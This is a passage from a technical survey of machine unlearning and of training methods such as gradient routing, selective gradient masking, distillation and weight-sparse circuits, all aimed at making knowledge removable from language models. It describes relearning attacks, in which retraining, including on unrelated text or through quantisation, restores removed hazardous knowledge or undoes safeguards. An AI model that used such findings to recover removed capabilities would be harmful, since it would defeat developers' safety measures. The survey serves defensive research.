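Method A's model passes 50% within 10 steps of retraining, while method B's takes more than 100, much like the model that never learned the behaviour. Method A therefore left something behind that made relearning easy, even though it looked better just after removal. A single test after 1,000 steps would miss this difference because all three models have caught up by then.

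Real methods can differ in this way too. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared two methods at points where their accuracy on the removed knowledge was almost identical. After the same retraining, the model consistently recovered less of that knowledge with one method than with the other. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes measuring unlearning by the delay in relearning. But slow recovery doesn't prove removal, because some methods make a model harder to train without erasing what it knows.

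The test also needs the earlier control, which means removing a random set matched layer by layer and then retraining in the same way. If the behaviour disappears and returns in the same way as after the targeted pruning, general damage is enough to explain the result. The retraining data should include unrelated text as well as examples of the behaviour, since unrelated text can't teach the behaviour again.

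### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, developed a test for surviving knowledge that doesn't reteach it. They made a model unlearn a set of facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. If accuracy rises on the facts left out of retraining, the model must still have contained them.

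The experiments covered three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Gradient difference trains the model to do badly on the facts to be removed and well on other text. RMU disrupts the model's internal activations when those facts come up. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. For facts learned in the original training, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

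That percentage slightly exaggerates the recovery because it counts lucky guesses. Suppose that on questions with four options, the original model scores 60% and the unlearned one 53%. The ratio is 88%, but it falls to 80% after subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores. Even so, most of the knowledge had survived.

Deeb and Roger also checked the test on a case with a known answer. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, so the layers that had learned the birthdays did not change during unlearning. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the others back to 83%.

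Unlearning worked better in another experiment, where fine-tuning had added the birthdays and could change any layer. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, which is close to no recovery, since a model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Tests on planted facts, such as the sentences Chang and colleagues inserted, may therefore make removal look easier than it is for knowledge learned in ordinary training.

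However, failing to recover the facts would not prove that they were gone. If a method suppressed each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not restore the others.

### Suppressing knowledge instead of erasing it

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the mechanism behind this kind of recovery. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the score of an answer. Unlearning could reduce that contribution to zero, or leave it alone and train another neuron to subtract 3. The output would be the same, but later training that disturbed the subtracting neuron could bring the answer back. Yang and colleagues call such subtracting neurons "spurious unlearning neurons".

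Researchers measured each neuron's influence on the answer's probability with a slope score like the one in *Skeletonization*. With most unlearning methods, negative influence grew more than positive influence shrank. The researchers then developed SSIUU, which adds a penalty to the unlearning method gradient difference to discourage new negative influence.

The next table shows accuracy on removed facts about celebrities after retraining on either a separate tenth of the removed facts or 1,000 unrelated instructions with answers. Gradient ascent trains the model to do badly on the facts, and NPO is a gentler version of it.

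| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, other removed facts | Llama 3.2 3B, unrelated data | Qwen 2.5 3B, other removed facts | Qwen 2.5 3B, unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 16.7% | 52.6% | 63.6% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 33.3% | 27.8% | 23.3% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 14.3% | 42.1% | 23.8% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.6% | 23.3% | 18.2% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 13.3% | 4.8% | 13.0% |

Every model started at 0%, because Yang and colleagues tested only questions it had answered wrongly after unlearning. But each question had three options, and a model that knew nothing could get about a third right by changing its guesses, so only scores well above 33% are good evidence that knowledge returned. By that standard, retraining on other removed facts often restored knowledge, but retraining on unrelated data clearly did so only for gradient ascent in Qwen. The low scores for SSIUU are encouraging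 but could mean that retraining changed few of the model's answers.

Sondej and colleagues suggest that suppressed knowledge is hard to erase because gradients no longer reach a circuit once it is inactive, so further unlearning can't change it. They haven't tested this explanation directly, but it motivates their method, MUDMAN, which retrains a copy of the model on the unwanted behaviour and uses the copy to calculate the unlearning updates.

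Ordinary fine-tuning can suppress a behaviour long before it erases the underlying ability. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol had several interchangeable expansions, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of those expansions. The models soon stopped producing the omitted expansions, but still treated them as equivalent to the others when they appeared in a prompt. It took orders of magnitude more training for the models to lose this ability.

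Dividing the learning rate by 10 made suppression take about 10 times as long, while the internal representation took about 100 times as long to be lost. Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to random drift in the weights. They found a similar separation between suppression and loss in a bilingual model fine-tuned on one language.

Testing an image classifier's outputs can miss traces of a class that remain in its internal features. In *UnAct*, Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) weakened the units that responded most to one class until the classifier no longer recognised it. Neither their method nor the two they compared it with removed the class from the features that feed the final classification. On the usual measures, simply blocking the class's output came as close to a retrained model as any of these methods. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) found that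 the more an unlearned classifier's features differed from those of a model trained without the data, the more the two models diverged after partial relearning.

### When unrelated training restores knowledge

Earlier work had concluded that removed knowledge returns mainly after training on the same topic. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) attributed this conclusion partly to an unfair comparison. The earlier tests used one pass through each dataset, but the datasets differed in size, so some models received more training steps. When they used equal numbers of steps and compared the best score each model reached during training, the advantage of on-topic text largely disappeared. For knowledge about Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text had a similar effect.

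They then made a model unlearn facts about ten invented authors. Training it on questions asking for other authors' names restored the missing names more than training it on other facts about the same ten people. The form of the text therefore mattered more than its subject, so a test that uses only text about the unlearned subject may underestimate how much knowledge remains.

O'Brien and colleagues found that further training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid safeguards added after training but left their filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology unchanged. This is good evidence that the safeguards had suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it. In *CATA* (2026), a model that had unlearned some image classes partly recovered them after unlearning others. Rounding a model's weights to lower precision, which engineers do to save memory, has also undone some unlearning,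 according to a paper cited in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025).

### Distillation into a fresh network

Distillation trains one network to copy another's outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it to test whether making a model's outputs match those of a model that never learned a behaviour is enough to remove that behaviour. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English only, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages until their predictions almost matched.

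When researchers retrained a formerly bilingual model and an English-only model on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A network that started from random weights and was trained to copy the same predictions learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The formerly bilingual model's weights had therefore kept something that its outputs did not show. The same happened when the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

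In practice, nobody has a perfect English-only model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary unlearning to suppress the skill, then distilled the resulting model into a new network. Distillation always slowed relearning, in some cases almost to the rate of a model trained on filtered data.

| Method | Original weights | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Some deleted, the rest kept | Near-complete recovery in DistilBERT, partial recovery of harmful responses in Orgad and colleagues' models |
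| Gradient-based unlearning | Adjusted | Most knowledge from original training recovered |
| Distillation after unlearning | Replaced | Much slower relearning, sometimes close to a model that never learned the skill |

We can't use the table to rank pruning against gradient-based unlearning, because the models and tasks differ. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a gradient-based method that resisted relearning better than several others but still fell short of retraining without the data.

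Distillation costs far more than either alternative because it trains a new network. Lee and colleagues reduced the cost with UNDO, which starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

starting weights = (1 − *α*) × unlearned weights + *αβ* × random weights

Here *β* sets the size of the random weights. Raising *α* destroys more of the original network, which slows relearning but makes the repair take more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of training on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80% of the computation. UNDO did less well on Gemma 2 2B, an existing language model, where it slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by an average of 4.88%. Other methods had a similar trade-off on this model. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled for too short a time, since they used only 0.015% as much data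 as the model's original training.

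## Models trained so that behaviours occupy separate weights

Developers can control where a model stores a behaviour during training, rather than distilling a finished model into a new one, so that nobody has to search for the right weights afterwards. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) cites Lo and colleagues' finding that pruned models quickly relearn concepts, and suggests that the exact subnetwork for a task may be very hard to identify in a finished model. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives a similar reason for training less tangled networks instead of trying to untangle ordinary ones. The methods below deliberately separate behaviours, which alignment training may already do by accident for harmful responses, as Orgad and colleagues found.

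### Ordinary pruning and interpretability

Pruning a finished network does little to make it easier to understand, although it would take less compute than training a network so that behaviours occupy separate weights. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) repeatedly removed 20% of a ResNet-50's remaining weights and fine-tuned it. They measured interpretability by counting the units that responded to recognisable concepts. Interpretability did not fall until they had removed so many weights that accuracy fell too, but pruning did little to improve it.

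Later results are mixed. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) pruned a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes. Removing 70% of the weights lowered its accuracy from 84.15% to 83.99%. Light pruning sharpened the maps that show which pixels influenced a decision. But once 30% of the weights were removed, the concepts behind the "parachute" class began to mix with unrelated textures and water scenes, and at 70% most of them were mixed or irrelevant. The researchers judged these concepts by eye and for one class only.

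The effect of pruning also depends on the type of network. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) found that interpretability scores held steady or rose in pruned convolutional networks but generally fell in vision transformers. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning made a vision transformer's weights more modular but did not make its computation more modular.

### Training with almost all weights at zero

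Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step they applied magnitude pruning, keeping only the largest entries in each weight matrix and setting the rest to zero. A deleted weight could return, because the optimiser still calculated an update for it. The models began dense and became sparser over the first half of training, until about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest ones. With so few connections, a neuron can't easily serve many behaviours, and the model can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

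The researchers tested this with 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit of nodes, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or one entry of the residual stream as a layer reads or writes it. Every node has a trainable number *τ* between −1 and 1. The node works normally if *τ* is positive, and otherwise takes its average value over the training data. The search trains these numbers with a variant of straight-through gradients that uses the slope of a smooth curve. It minimises:

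task loss + *c* × number of nodes kept

where *c* sets the price of a node. Afterwards, the researchers adjusted the number of nodes until the circuit just reached a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

Gao and colleagues found that a sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with similar loss on ordinary code. Part of the gap arises because they measured size by counting edges, the nonzero weights between nodes in the circuit. If a dense model's circuit contains 50 inputs and 50 neurons that receive them, all 2,500 weights between them count, even if most have little effect. A sparse model has few such weights.

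The search used 256 pruning runs to tune the settings for each combination of model and task. This makes the comparison between the two models fair, but so many runs create more chances of finding a shortcut.

### A circuit for closing quotation marks

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and likewise for single marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in three steps:

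1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark from the end of the string.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where a positive value favours a double closing mark and a negative value a single one.

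The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance. More complicated circuits have more edges. The six channels that track how deeply Python lists are nested have 283, and parts omitted from the simplified description add another 1,217.

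The nesting circuit, however, led to a correct prediction about a new error in the full model. The circuit estimates depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give the same average, 0.1, as one among 10, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a short flat one. The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. The prediction would have been unlikely to succeed if the circuit were only an artefact of the search.

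Mean-ablating only the circuits' nodes sharply raised the loss on the task, which is evidence that the circuits are also necessary for it. The test does not show that those nodes serve only that task. The components of the quotation circuit have 32 edges that the circuit doesn't use, so deleting whole nodes might disturb other behaviours. Deleting only the nine weights could disturb them less.

The researchers acknowledge that replacing the deleted parts with their average values is an imperfect test of faithfulness. In control experiments on similar sparse models, Drori found a circuit even for a nonsense task, which is another reason to check each circuit against the full model.

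### The cost, and a bridge to ordinary models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of the problem is that scattered nonzero weights make poor use of the fast GPU units that multiply dense blocks of numbers. An H100 GPU can do about 989 trillion operations per second in those units, but only about 60 trillion elsewhere. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

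The researchers therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They connected the two with "bridges", which translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back before every attention and MLP layer. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrids, which start in one model and switch to the other partway through, for matching the dense model's predictions.

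In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar change to a signal for lines that end in a colon had a weaker effect. These early results come from a four-layer model and involve steering activations. Deleting a behaviour from the dense model would still require finding the weights that produce it.

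### Interpreting single weights

A circuit describes what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description could cover everything a weight does. They set one MLP weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write rules for recognising those tokens. For example, one weight mattered when the current token was "import" or "from".

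To score a rule, they restored the weight only on tokens where the rule applied, then only on the other tokens. If removing the weight raises the loss by 10 units and restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 2, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it only on the other tokens leaves an increase of 9, those tokens account for 10%. The score is the lower of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. A rule also fails if it applies to more than half of all tokens, since a rule that always applies would recover the whole effect.

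The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The last column requires a reliably good average over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

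*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the conference abstract for this work, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the single-sample column. The stricter test lowers all the figures but widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models. Drori's two models give the clearest comparison because they share an architecture and training data.

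These descriptions cover when a weight matters, not what it computes, and the rules can refer only to nearby tokens. Pass rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same. Even in the best model, 85% of nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Deleting a weight with a narrow, well-tested description should be fairly safe, but most weights don't yet have one.

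### Gradient routing

Sparse training makes all of a model's circuits simpler without choosing where any of them goes. Gradient routing instead assigns chosen data to chosen parts of the network. Cloud and colleagues leave the forward pass unchanged and put a mask *m* on the gradients:

value passed on = *m* × activation + (1 − *m*) × copy of the activation that blocks gradients

The activation's value is the same whatever *m* is, but the example can train the weights behind it only if *m* is above 0. To make a behaviour removable, the researchers add spare neurons, let the unwanted examples train mainly those neurons, and delete them after training. A short round of further training then repairs the damage from the deletion.

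Routing a few examples to one region of a network can also make that region learn related material. In a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one entry of the residual stream, but that entry also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They call this absorption. Once the chosen region has learned something useful, it reduces the errors on related examples that nobody labelled, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same thing.

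The first removal test used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, and the target was any story that mentioned forests or trees. When only some of those stories were labelled, routing removed more than filtering the labelled ones out of the training data did, even after retraining on 64 target stories. But routing also worsened performance on other stories, especially when more data was routed. When every target story was labelled, filtering resisted retraining better.

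They then trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model and routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. The table shows loss on biology text and general educational text. For the last column, they repaired the model with 32 steps of general training, retrained it on two biology examples, and recorded the lowest loss on biology text.

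| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| The same, without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| General educational text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Deletion alone did more damage to general text than to biology, so the routed neurons were not specific to biology. Biology showed the greater damage only after repair, when its loss was 0.182 above its starting point, compared with 0.032 for general text. Biology knowledge was therefore harder to recover than general ability, even for words the researchers had not routed. But retraining on two examples is a mild test, and Cloud and colleagues caution that the results depend heavily on which data and neurons they choose.

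### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, changed the mask so that it discards updates to protected weights after all the gradients have been calculated normally. The earlier mask blocked the gradient at an activation, which stopped it from reaching earlier layers and disrupted their training. It also left some weights unprotected, because the weights that carry a neuron's output onwards still received updates.

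They train on three kinds of data:

- **Labelled target examples** update only the removable weights.
- **Labelled ordinary examples** run with the removable weights set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- **Unlabelled examples** train the whole model as usual.

In their main experiment, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with biology as the target for removal. The removable part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each block. The table compares the model after deletion with models trained on filtered data. The middle columns give the compute penalty, where 5% means that an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 5% less training. The last column gives the number of steps of retraining on biology needed to match an ordinary model.

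| Method | Penalty, biology | Penalty, related sciences | Penalty, general topics | Steps to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |
| Filtering out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Filtering out biology and related sciences | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general topics because the training steps saved by filtering were used on those topics. Masking hurt performance only a little on general topics but a lot in medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which overlap with biology.

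An ordinary model that had unlearned biology with RMU relearned it in only 50 steps. The masked model took about as long to relearn biology as the filtered models, which served as controls because they had learned little of it in the first place. A model that is worse overall might also relearn slowly, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models from earlier in training, whose general performance matched the masked model's. The masked model still took about as long to relearn as the one trained without biology articles. It recovered faster at first, though, so masking may have removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

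The method still works well when some labels are missing. Researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target for removal, and left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After deletion, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. Leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but that range is too small to predict what would happen in a model with billions of parameters.

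One training run could in principle produce a full model for trusted users and a safer one for everyone else. But with the main settings, the model was poor at biology even before deletion, with a penalty of 85%. Looser masking reduced this penalty to 30%, and the penalty after deletion was still 88%.

### Searching afterwards or separating in advance

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) directly compared separating memorised text during training with two ways of locating it afterwards. They trained a 344-million-parameter model on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 others, each repeated 128 times so that the model memorised them. They then tried to remove the memorised stories using hard concrete masks and integrated gradients, which Chang and colleagues had used to find neurons.

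Hard concrete masks damaged the model's performance on new stories, while integrated gradients did less damage but left much of the memorised text. When the researchers attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories, integrated gradients removed the memorised text very effectively and did little damage. Planted random text is therefore easier to remove than natural text, which probably shares neurons with the model's ordinary language skills. The researchers also prove that training a simple linear network can favour such sharing, because reusing existing directions can require smaller weights than adding a separate one. The proof relies on strong assumptions, so the experiment is better evidence.

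Masking gradients alone did not solve the problem. The masked model learned more slowly because most of its neurons never trained on the repeated stories, and deleting the memorisation neurons then made the model even worse. Suppose the right output for an ordinary text is 1 and a memorisation neuron happens to add 0.3. The other neurons learn to supply 0.7, so deleting the memorisation neuron leaves the output at 0.7 instead of 1. Shilov and colleagues' method addresses this by switching off the removable weights on some ordinary examples.

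Memorization Sinks describes a different way to separate memorised text from general skills. In the main experiment, 70% of the MLP neurons in each layer were active on all text, and the other 30% formed a pool. Each passage had an identifier that switched on its own fixed set of neurons, about a third of the pool. Every passage trained the shared neurons, so they could learn general skills from the repeated stories, but other text kept overwriting what they had memorised about any one story. Each story's pool neurons were active less often, so its details lasted longer there. After training, the researchers deleted the whole pool.

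This removed more of the memorised text than either search method for the same drop in performance. The model did about as well on new stories as an ordinary model trained on the same data. On the repeated stories, its loss rose to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them, so some memorisation remained. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the method closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated passages and the loss on new ones.

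The result favours separating in advance over only two methods, both of which delete neurons. Ghosal and colleagues did not test methods that delete single weights while preserving the model's performance on other text, such as BalancedSubnet, which damaged models less in Sakarvadia and colleagues' experiments. Ghosal and colleagues also left resistance to extraction attacks for future work, so it is unclear how quickly retraining would bring the stories back.

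### What has to be known beforehand

The largest models tested had 1.7 billion parameters in experiments on separating memorised text and 0.7 billion in experiments on separating a subject such as virology. Applying the methods to a larger model means deciding what to separate before the most expensive stage of training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to avoid this by moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts in a mixture-of-experts model that had already been trained. With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on a test of that knowledge after the experts were deleted, because masking controls which weights learn new information but does not remove what other weights already hold. Adding two mechanisms to remove the old knowledge from those weights helped, but a substantial amount remained until a final clean-up.

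Labels are another obstacle. Someone can label biology articles by topic, and Memorization Sinks needs only to recognise repeated passages. It worked when 10% of the repeats had the wrong identifier but much less well at 50%. A behaviour such as deception is harder to label because it isn't confined to one subject. Cloud and colleagues did separate two behaviours, but they knew exactly which two to look for. In their toy game, an agent could walk to either of two kinds of square. They routed labelled attempts for each kind to a separate module, then used only the module for the square they wanted. With labels available 5% of the time, this worked about as well as other methods with six times as many labels.

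Absorption can extend to unlabelled examples of a known category, but not to a category nobody thought of. If a harmful behaviour appears unexpectedly after training, no weights will be reserved for it. Weight-sparse training is the exception because it needs no list of behaviours, so researchers can search for a circuit once the behaviour appears. However, it needs the most compute of these methods and is the furthest from working in a large model.
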